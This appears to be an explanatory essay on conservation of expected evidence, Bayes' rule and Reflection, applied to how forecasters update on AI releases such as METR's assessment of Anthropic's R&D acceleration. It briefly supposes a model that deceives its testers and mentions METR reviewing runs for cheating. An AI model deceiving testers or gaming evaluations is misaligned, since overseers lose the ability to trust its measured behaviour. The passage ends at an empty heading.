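# Conservation of expected evidence and updating on AI capability releases

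## What it means to update on an AI release

A person's *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. Conservation of expected evidence is the rule of probability theory that her current credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to hold after seeing new evidence. People who follow artificial intelligence get new evidence every few weeks, when a company releases a model or someone publishes a measurement of one, and many of them revise their forecasts each time. The rule constrains those revisions for anyone who wants her beliefs to be consistent.

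In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that many people who had not worried about AI causing a catastrophe become much more worried when they try a strong new model and find it better than the last one. Carlsmith counted himself among them. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised. Becoming more worried makes sense for someone who did not expect AI to get so good so soon, or who also learned something else unexpected, such as that experts had begun to sign letters of warning. It makes much less sense for someone who was nearly sure that such a model would arrive and that it would frighten her, because she already had reason to be frightened.

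The pattern returned in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic's progress was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because AI models were helping to build their successors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), warnings from people who already feared an AI takeover grew sharply more urgent within weeks, and some former sceptics partly changed their minds. OpenAI then published its own figures, which showed only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

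Whether such a revision is reasonable depends on what the person had forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts when AI will reach various milestones, read METR's figures as implying that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They were surprised and revised their views substantially. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) made only minor updates, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publicly describing much the same thing for months. He argued that anyone making a major update must have got something wrong earlier.

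Both positions can be right. A forecaster who gave 4% to something that then seems to have happened should update, and the criticism applies to the original 4%. But learning something new is different from noticing an old mistake. Someone who notices an old mistake should still change her mind, though the release only prompted a correction she could have made a month earlier.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

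The right size for a revision depends on where the person started and on how well the evidence separates the claim from its rivals. Her credence before the evidence is the *prior*, and her credence after it is the *posterior*. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the probability that a claim is true against the probability that it is false, so that a credence of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

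posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI will be able to run its own research by the end of next year. She then sees a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

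Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible futures, the claim holds in 10. The result appears in 6 of those 10 (60%) and in 27 of the other 90 (30%). The claim therefore holds in 6 of the 33 futures with the result, which is again 18%. It holds in only 4 of the 67 futures without the result, so she would have dropped to 6% if the result had not appeared. The average of 18% and 6%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the 10% she started with.

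This calculation does not measure how impressive the result was. If an impressive demonstration had a 95% chance of appearing with the claim true and a 90% chance with it false, the forecaster moves from 10% to about 10.5%. This example puts numbers on Carlsmith's puzzle, since a model that everyone expected, whether or not they were worried, gives nobody much reason to change their view.

The same likelihood ratio also changes people's credences by different amounts, depending on where they start. A ratio of 2 raises a credence of 1% to about 2%, and a credence of 50% to about 67%. Two forecasters can therefore report very different shifts after a release even if they agree on how strong the evidence was.

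Ratios from successive pieces of evidence multiply. A second result with a ratio of 2 would move the forecaster's odds from 2:9 to 4:9, or 31%. But she has to work out the second ratio assuming she already knows the first result. If two newspapers report the same test, for example, the second report adds little or nothing to the evidence from the first.

Another easy mistake is to put the probability of the wrong event into the formula. The evidence in November was a published estimate, and METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The 4% that Lifland and colleagues cited was their probability for the speed-up itself. An estimate this uncertain can come out high when the truth is lower, so the chance that METR would publish a figure of about that size was presumably higher than 4%,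 and the report less surprising than the 4% suggests.

### What arrives in a release

A *capability release* is a new AI model, or a published result about one, from which the public learns what AI systems can do. A typical release has several parts, which different people publish, often on different days.

The developer supplies the model, which customers can try. It also publishes scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme, and a system card, which describes how the company tested the model's abilities and dangers. System cards can contain numbers that are relevant to forecasts but that few people notice. According to thezvi, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks before METR's assessment appeared. Demonstrations are less clearly defined. Mother Jones reported that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians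 claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Outsiders have observed only the claim until other mathematicians have checked such a proof.

Outside tests usually come later. For its standard measurement, METR runs a model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and has people review suspected cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, partly because developers may choose which scores to report.

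Some releases contain no new model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reported that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic rested partly on three internal models that had finished training between July and October and that the public could not use. Outsiders can learn of a capability months after it was developed, so a forecaster who dates progress by public releases will date some of it too late. She may also see little of the supporting evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

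### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Two summary measures recur in arguments over how fast AI is improving.

The *time horizon* is METR's measure of how hard a task an AI system can manage, expressed as the time a skilled human needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. When the paper appeared, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and forecasters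 have discussed its doubling time ever since.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. An AI usually finishes a task faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the AI can do half of whatever a given employee does in two hours, because the tasks are tidy and self-contained and the human times come from people new to the problem. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

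The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI computes from several dozen benchmarks. One benchmark is useful only for a while, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many benchmarks into one long scale. They gave each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and searched for the values that best reproduce the known scores under this equation:

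score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR's headline figure, based on the AECI, was that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times their previous rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

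Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but predictions from their single capability score accounted on average for about 81% of the variation in actual results on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. A developer's table may list twenty scores, but after the first handful a reader can predict the others fairly well. Each further score therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and multiplying twenty ratios as if the scores were independent would badly overstate the evidence. The new information is in the results that differ from the predictions. For instance, Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which is weak evidence about what Anthropic trains for.

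### Present capability, timelines and catastrophe

A likelihood ratio is always specific to a claim. After a release, people revise their views on how capable AI is now, when it will reach later levels, and how likely catastrophe is. The same release can be strong evidence on one of these questions and weak evidence on another.

A release bears most directly on what AI can do now, but the answer depends on the kind of work. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster who cares about automated research has to decide how much of her claim depends on work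 that a computer can check.

A *timeline* is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level needs to be stated because people who compare timelines often have different events in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi lists several, including the first system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. The AI Futures Project uses defined milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

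In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why they had changed their dates for the Automated Coder milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he gave it even odds, from late 2029 to mid-2028. New measurements, including one of Claude Opus 4.6, had helped persuade him that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than the 5.5 he had assumed. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate if growth stays exponential. He therefore used the same model twice, as evidence of how fast AI was moving and of how far it still had to go. This is sound if his impression of the model reflected something its measured horizon had missed, but otherwise he counted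 some of the evidence twice.

The November revision was larger and concerned the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median for it moved from about 2030 to 2027, and all the forecasters in his group now thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. thezvi agreed with the direction of the revision but still put the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat under 50%.

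In most of these arguments, *catastrophe* means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Public statements are often vaguer or concern something else. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, told audiences in November that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Either could happen without being a catastrophe in this sense. When Lifland wrote that he feared humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Readers need to know which outcome someone means before they can tell how far that person has updated on catastrophe.

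A large change in someone's AI timeline can change their probability of catastrophe by only a few percentage points, as Carlsmith's 2021 estimates illustrate. He put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of just under 8% if such systems are built. News that made their arrival certain, and changed nothing else, could have raised his 5% only to that figure. To go higher, he would have needed evidence about what happens once the systems exist, or a reason to think that an earlier arrival makes them more dangerous.

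## Why expected future credence must equal present credence

Carlsmith's 5% was a weighted average of the risk if someone built the relevant AI systems (just under 8%) and the risk if nobody did (zero). Every credence is likewise an average of the credences you would hold after each possible result of an observation, weighted by how likely you think each result is.

### One yes-or-no observation

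Let H be a hypothesis and E the event that a forecaster sees a certain result. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The conditional probability P(H|E), her credence in H on the supposition that E happens, equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). Substituting this, and doing the same for not-E, gives

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The left side is her credence today. If she updates by Bayes' rule, P(H|E) is the credence she will hold after seeing the result, and P(H|not-E) is the one she will hold if it fails to appear. The right side is therefore the average of her two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. Rearranging the terms shows how the two possible updates balance:

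[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not-E)] × P(not-E)

The forecaster who started at 10% and was waiting for a result with a likelihood ratio of 2 had a 33% chance of rising by 8.2 percentage points and a 67% chance of falling by 4.0. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 2.7 points in both directions, so her expected change was zero.

The same equation implies that absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Unless she was already certain whether E would happen, if seeing E would raise her credence, the left side is positive, so the right side is too, and not seeing E must lower her credence. But the drop can be tiny. Suppose she gives 10% to the claim that some company has secretly automated its research. She thinks an employee would leak this within the month with probability 2% if it is true, and that a false leak would appear with probability 0.1% if it isn't. A leak would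 raise her credence to 69%, but a month without one would lower it only to 9.8%, because silence was likely either way. Not seeing a leak is evidence only if she could have noticed one, so someone who never reads the news learns nothing from not having read about a leak.

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers treated opposite facts as proof of guilt. They took a bad life as proof, but also a good life, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison the same way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, used Spee's account to explain why expected future credence must equal present credence, and gave the rule the name that people who write about AI risk now use. If a good life makes witchcraft more probable, a bad life has to make it less probable. Someone watching a single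 trial would have heard only half of the accusers' argument, and Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

The same mistake turns up in arguments about AI. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone who worried about AI say he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That position is inconsistent, because if an experimental result would make him more worried, its absence has to make him at least slightly less worried.

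### The general form and the martingale

Most releases have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster at 20% on some claim is waiting for a benchmark score. She gives a low score a 25% chance, and it would take her to 8%. A middling score has a 50% chance and would take her to 18%, and a high score has a 25% chance and would take her to 36%. The weighted contributions are 2, 9 and 9 points, which add up to 20. The proof is the same as before, with one term for each outcome, and the general rule is

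E[P(H|E)] = P(H)

where E[...] stands for the probability-weighted average and the E inside is whatever evidence turns up. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, derives this for probability spaces in general, including evidence that can take infinitely many values. He also points out a condition that is easy to miss: the person must already have probabilities for the hypothesis and for everything she might learn about it. Someone who changes her mind because she has met a new argument, with no new data, falls outside this idealisation.

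The rule also covers expected quantities, such as the average year in which a forecaster thinks some milestone will arrive, but not medians, which most forecasters publish. Suppose she gives 60% to 2028 and 40% to 2040, and will soon find out which is right. Her median is 2028 now, but afterwards it will be 2028 with probability 60% and 2040 with probability 40%, which averages to late 2032. She can therefore expect her median to move later, on average, without having made a mistake. Her average year is late 2032 now, and its expected value after she finds out is the same.

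For a series of releases, write p₀ for her credence today, p₁ for her credence after the next release, and so on. Applying the rule at each step gives

E[pₙ₊₁ | everything known at step n] = pₙ

A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. If three releases in a row have raised her credence, the expected change at the fourth is still zero, because her current credence should already account for any tendency for rises to follow rises. Only the average change must be zero, so the more likely direction of the next change may still be easy to guess.

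The weights in these averages are the forecaster's own probabilities, so other people can reasonably expect her credence to change. An onlooker who knew that the 10% forecaster's claim was true would expect her to rise to 13.3%, because the favourable result would then be more likely than she thinks. An onlooker who knew it was false would expect her to fall to 9.6%. She weights these two cases at 10% and 90%, so her average is still 10%. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* illustrates this with two equally probable models. If a model's probability is expected to rise from 50% to 60% when the model is true, it must be expected to fall to 40% when the model is false. Evidence tends to move people towards the truth, but a person who does not know whether a claim is true cannot use that fact to adjust her credence in advance.

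### From Goldstein to Reflection

The rule is older than its popular name. The statistician Michael Goldstein published a version in 1983, in *The Prevision of a Prevision* ("prevision" is a statistician's word for an expected value). A year later the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, which he called Reflection. Where P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ her credence at some later time, it reads

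P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Under Reflection, if she supposes that she will later give A a probability of 30%, then on that supposition she should give it 30% now. She treats her future self as an expert. The averaging rule follows because her present credence is the average of these conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each future credence is. The averaging rule does not imply Reflection, since someone who expected to be too confident half the time and equally too cautious the other half could get the average right while distrusting every one of her future credences.

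A second difference is that the proof above used conditional probabilities, which are all part of what she thinks today, while Reflection is about the credence she will actually have tomorrow. That credence will match today's conditional probability only if she carries out the update she now thinks correct. Troffaes and Goldstein point out that the mathematics doesn't guarantee she will, and that she can always reconsider information she already has. Van Fraassen therefore needed a further argument, and he used one based on a bet.

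### The $30 ticket

Carlsmith's example of such a bet involves a forecaster who has never properly imagined a much stronger AI. She is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it is not, or 18% overall. Someone offers her $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. She agrees, because she expects to value the ticket at $20 in that case.

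The model is released and is scary smart. She tries it and is badly frightened, and her credence in catastrophe is now 50%. She now thinks the ticket she sold for $30 is worth $50. If she had known she would react this way to such a model, and had thought the reaction correct, her overall credence at the start would have been 42%.

This is only an expected loss, since she keeps the $30 if no catastrophe comes. Two more bets make the loss certain. When her credence in catastrophe reaches 50%, the buyer sells the ticket back to her for $50, which she now thinks is fair. She loses $20 this way, but only if the model is scary smart, so before the release the buyer also offers her a side bet that pays her $4 if it is and costs her $16 if it is not. She thinks this bet is fair too, because her credence that the model will be scary smart is 80%.

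| | Scary smart, catastrophe | Scary smart, no catastrophe | Not scary smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells the ticket for $30 | −$70 | +$30 | $0 |
| She buys it back for $50 | +$50 | −$50 | $0 |
| Side bet on the model | +$4 | +$4 | −$16 |
| Total | −$16 | −$16 | −$16 |

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. The person finds each bet acceptable when she makes it, but together they lose her money whatever happens. Since nobody could collect on human extinction, the tickets serve only to show that her two sets of prices are inconsistent. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the general recipe, which gives a sure loss equal to the chance of the observation times the gap between the two prices. Here that is 80% of $20, or $16.

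To exploit her, the buyer has to know beforehand that an alarmingly capable model will move her credence to 50%. If she is as likely to underreact as to overreact, he cannot tell whether to start by buying the ticket from her or selling it to her. The argument therefore works only against someone who predictably overreacts or underreacts, so a single surprising jump does not expose her to it.

Some critics replied that a sensible person would foresee the later bets and refuse the first one. Skyrms (1993) tightened the definition of a Dutch book to meet this objection and found that the argument for updating by Bayes' rule still worked.

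### When a later credence deserves no trust

Van Fraassen used the same kind of bet to defend Reflection, but that argument seems to prove too much. *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (Christensen 1991) criticises both the principle and the argument. In its best-known example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If a person knows she is about to take LSQ, Reflection requires her to be 99% confident already that she can fly, which is absurd.

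Present credence also need not equal expected future credence when someone expects to forget evidence or be swayed by fear. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget the meal and remember only that he has spaghetti one evening in ten. His future credence that he ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but he can see it on his plate now. In Carlsmith's example, someone afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate while she is still at home.

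Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from such cases. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher denied that rationality requires Reflection. Christensen thought that a person's beliefs at different times have no more need to agree than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could reason or plan if her earlier and later selves were as unconnected as strangers. Van Fraassen (1995) answered the critics with a more general principle that does not need exact probabilities. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. A forecaster who expects to end up somewhere between 10% and 40% after the next release, whatever it shows, cannot consistently be at 5% today.

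Briggs's own solution is to state the conditions under which Reflection holds. The person must be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and that what she takes herself to have learned will be true. Updating properly includes keeping her memories. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own credences and that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Under these conditions Reflection follows from the probability axioms. When she doubts her future self, she should correct for the error she expects:

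P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is how far she expects r to exceed the credence her evidence will support. Briggs works this out for a case of Maher's, in which a magician named Persi is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows how the coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. If he reports heads, the right credence in heads is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10%. Your credence will be 100%, so D is 5 percentage points. A forecaster about to watch a polished company demonstration can do the same calculation if she knows roughly how much such events tend to inflate her credence.

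The formula also allows a second reading of the $30 ticket. If the forecaster regards her 50% as panic, and thinks the evidence will support only 20%, then D is 30 points and her original figure needs no correction. She would still lose money on the bets if she did panic. But Briggs distinguishes incoherence from what Briggs calls self-doubt. Believing a contradiction is incoherent, because a person who does so cannot be right about everything in any possible situation. Self-doubt includes believing that some of one's own beliefs are contradictory, and a person may have excellent evidence for this. Briggs counts failing to update by Bayes' rule as incoherence, and merely expecting to fail as self-doubt, which can be perfectly reasonable.

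Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, asks whether these counterexamples should make people distrust every argument from bets made at different times, including the one for Bayes' rule. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) gives a reason to keep the argument for Bayes' rule. Without the assumption that people are infallible in certain ways, someone who violates Reflection but updates by Bayes' rule faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by any other rule still does.

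One of Briggs's cases resembles the week of a model release. A scientist at a small university thinks she has made a breakthrough, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Luc Bovens, who devised the original version of the case, thought she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs holds that she should lower her credence now, provided she expects her later doubts to rest on accurate evidence. If Briggs is right, a forecaster whose excitement about new models usually fades after a month of use should discount that excitement on the first day.

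### Carlsmith's trust in the closer view

The ticket seller should have started at 42% if her later self judges better, or stayed at 20% after seeing a scary smart model if her earlier self does. Carlsmith mostly sides with the later self. He says his future self will have much more data, and that people can't take some things in until they see them up close. He compares this to the start of a war, when recruits may agree in the abstract that the trenches will be terrible without feeling it in their gut. He came to distrust his own 5% in the same way. When he pictured himself facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% afraid.

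The point about data is sound, but it supports the ticket seller less than it seems to. Her 20% already assumed that the model would be scary smart, so learning just that cannot justify a move to 50%. She may also have learned something else, such as that the model deceives its testers. But then her 20% should have been an average over scary smart models that deceive and ones that do not, and some of them should have left her calmer. At most 40% of them could have taken her to 50% or higher, even if all the rest took her to zero. If she thinks that nearly any scary smart model would have frightened her this much, either her original 20% or her current 50% is wrong.

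Carlsmith's second reason bears more on how much a catastrophe matters than on how likely it is. He says that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count while the soldier knows what a casualty means. A credence is more like the count, but a vague picture of advanced AI can distort a credence too. Carlsmith admits that he once failed to imagine that people would talk to capable AI systems, although he had already used Siri. Someone who cannot picture advanced AI may give catastrophe a low probability only because nothing comes to mind, and seeing such AI up close would then correct an error.

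Gut feelings can also react to things that carry no new information. In 2023 Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI characters in a small simulated town and felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. A friend had predicted such simulations to him months earlier, and he had not doubted it, so he considers this reaction a mistake. He has also noticed that achievements that sounded alarming in advance can seem ordinary when they arrive, because the rest of life goes on as before. He thinks people should trust the later view in these cases too. This consistency is essential, because someone who trusted her future self only when it was more frightened would make the same mistake as Spee's judges.

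Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, but a forecaster can partly test it. She can pick questions that will be answered within a year, forecast them the day before a release and again the day after, and later check which forecasts were more accurate. That would give her an estimate of D for her own first impressions. It would not settle her credence in catastrophe, which may depend on quite different judgements, but it would give her more to go on than how strong the impression felt.

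### Ambiguous evidence

The philosopher Kevin Dorst challenges the rule, arguing that a rational person can sometimes expect her credence to shift in a particular direction on average, even without drugs or forgetting. This can happen when her evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that she cannot be sure what the rational response to it is.

His main illustration is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a coin and shows her a string of letters with some blanks. If the coin landed heads, the blanks can be filled to make a word, and otherwise they cannot. If she finds a word, she knows that the coin landed heads. If she finds none, she may have a faint sense that a word is there, without being able to tell whether this is a real clue. Suppose that she finds the word half the time when there is one. Suppose also that her credence in heads rationally ends up at two thirds when there is a word that she misses,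 and at one third when there is none. Her average credence is then

¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = 7/12

which is about 58%, although she started at 50%. Her credences have also become more accurate on average, so the exercise was worth doing.

One reply is that she should update only on the fact that she found no word. Heads then has a probability of one third in every such case, and the average returns to 50%. But this ignores the faint clue, and with these numbers it makes her less accurate. A stronger reply is that she could look at her own credence. Her credence is two thirds here only when there is a word, so if she notices that it is two thirds, she should raise it to 100%. The drift therefore depends on her not knowing exactly what her credence is, which violates one of Briggs's conditions. Dorst can accept this, since he claims that real people lack perfect access to their own minds or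 to what their evidence supports.

The dispute matters more for impressions of a model than for published scores. A tester who finds a new ability knows she has found it, but if she finds nothing, she may have asked the wrong questions. If Dorst is right, she might reasonably drift towards thinking the model capable. But a forecaster who writes down her credences can notice if they drift in one direction over several releases, and she then has little excuse for not correcting the drift, even if the evidence is ambiguous.

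### Ignoring the evidence altogether

A person can satisfy the rule and still be a bad forecaster. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and keeps it there whatever happens has an expected future credence of 20%. She also satisfies Reflection, because her future self will agree with her. But she violates Bayes' rule if any of the evidence she ignores bears on the question. Satisfying conservation of expected evidence also doesn't show that 20% was a sensible starting point.

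She could also roll a five-sided die every time a company released a model, becoming certain of catastrophe on a 1 and certain of safety on anything else. Her average would again be 20%. She would violate Reflection, since the roll has no bearing on whether catastrophe happens, but checking only her average would not reveal this. Statistical tests of real forecasters therefore have to measure how far their credences move and take into account what happened afterwards.

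## When the direction of an update can be predicted

A rational person can sometimes predict which way her next update will go. People often state the rule too strongly and say she never can, because she would already have moved. Carlsmith gives a counterexample. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and you are about to open the newspaper that will tell you. You can also be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise. But it would rise by only one point, to 100%, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, to zero. The expected change is zero, so you have no reason to move before you open the paper.

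In his other example, the ticket seller starts at a 42% chance of catastrophe, as she should have if she trusted her frightened later self. That figure is the weighted average of a 50% chance if GPT-6 is scary smart, which she thinks is 80% likely, and a 10% chance if it is not. When the model appears, she has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out. If the model is scary smart and she moves to 50%, she has made the update she said was likely, and nobody can accuse her of having ignored something obvious.

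Someone who believes the stronger version of the rule will overcorrect. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten claims, her rival gives 99% to each, and nine of the claims turn out to be true. A common way to measure error is to square the gap between forecast and outcome and average over the claims. By this measure the forecaster scores 0.090 and the rival 0.098, where lower is better, because the rival's extra error on the false claim is larger than her total advantage on the nine true ones. Yet in nine cases out of ten, the forecaster's probability rises to the rival's 99% as evidence comes in, which makes the rival seem to have been ahead all along.

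### Why credences tend to drift towards the truth

The newspaper reader expected to move towards what she already believed, which is the usual case. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election and is about to watch a debate. If candidates who win debates are more likely to win elections, she should expect the candidate to win the debate too. If the eventual winner of the election wins the debate 80% of the time, her confidence has a 74% chance of rising to 97% and a 26% chance of falling to 69%, so her expected confidence after the debate is still 90%.

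More generally, suppose that some evidence points the right way with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. A person whose credence is *p* should expect it to favour the claim with probability

½ + ½ × (2p − 1) × (2a − 1)

When a forecaster's credence is 50%, an upward and a downward update are equally likely, so she cannot predict the direction. The surer she is and the more reliable the evidence, the easier the direction is to predict.

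Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove a result that covers evidence of any kind. If a claim is true, then a person's posterior, averaged over the evidence that the truth would produce, is at least as high as her prior, and it is higher unless the evidence is useless. They trace the idea to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing, but none of the many colleagues they asked had heard of it. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, found a stronger result with a one-line proof. If *p* is her prior and *q* is a posterior she might end up with, then

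P(posterior = q | claim true) = (q/p) × P(posterior = q)

Take the forecaster at 20% who was waiting for a benchmark score. A high score would take her to 36%, so the claim is true in 36% of the futures with a high score, against 20% of all futures. High scores are therefore 36/20, or 1.8, times as likely if the claim is true as she now thinks they are. The same calculation for each score gives this table:

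| Score | Her posterior | Chance, as she sees it | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 25% | 10% | 29% |
| Middling | 18% | 50% | 45% | 51% |
| High | 36% | 25% | 45% | 20% |
| Average posterior | | 20% | 25.1% | 18.7% |

She thinks the claim is probably false, and there is a 75% chance that she will become more confident that it is false. Even if the claim is true, there is a 55% chance that her credence in it will fall. In that case, her credence rises on average only because the rises are larger than the falls.

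Francetich and Kreps give a starker example. Alice gives a 10% chance to a die being loaded so that it shows a five one time in five instead of one time in six. If it is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her next throw will show another number and lower her credence to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, so her expected credence if the die is loaded is just above 10%. The same pattern holds for any claim whose evidence comes in rare, dramatic pieces, including the claim that a company has secretly automated its research.

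Even on average, evidence can lower a forecaster's credence in a true claim if the claim could be true in more than one way. Hart and Rinott give an abstract example whose numbers can be applied to AI risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely: no catastrophe, a catastrophe after plenty of warning, and a catastrophe after little warning. The chance of a frightening incident this year is 3/8 in the first, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Her credence in catastrophe is 67%. An incident would raise it to 77%, and a quiet year would lower it to 55%. If she is in fact in the third future, an incident and a quiet year are equally likely, so her average credence after a year is 65.7%. She has made no mistake. Her credence falls on average because a quiet year is slightly more likely in that future than she expected.

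### Watching other people update

A person can expect other people's credences to move towards hers on average, even though she cannot expect her own to move in a particular direction. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove this in *Information Validates the Prior* for two people, Anne and Bob, who start with different priors but agree on how likely the evidence is under each possibility. Suppose Anne gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 20%, and both are about to see a test that is right 80% of the time. Anne thinks the test will probably favour the claim, so she expects Bob to rise to 36% on average. Bob likewise expects Anne to fall to 64% on average. The result always holds for claims that are either true or false, but for quantities such as the date of a milestone it needs further conditions, chiefly that stronger results always point to higher values.

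If someone who has long feared AI is right about the danger, even sceptics who update perfectly will tend to move towards her view, release after release. She may conclude that they are bad at updating, but their movement is some evidence that she is right and much weaker evidence that they reason badly.

### Growing more worried about something unlikely

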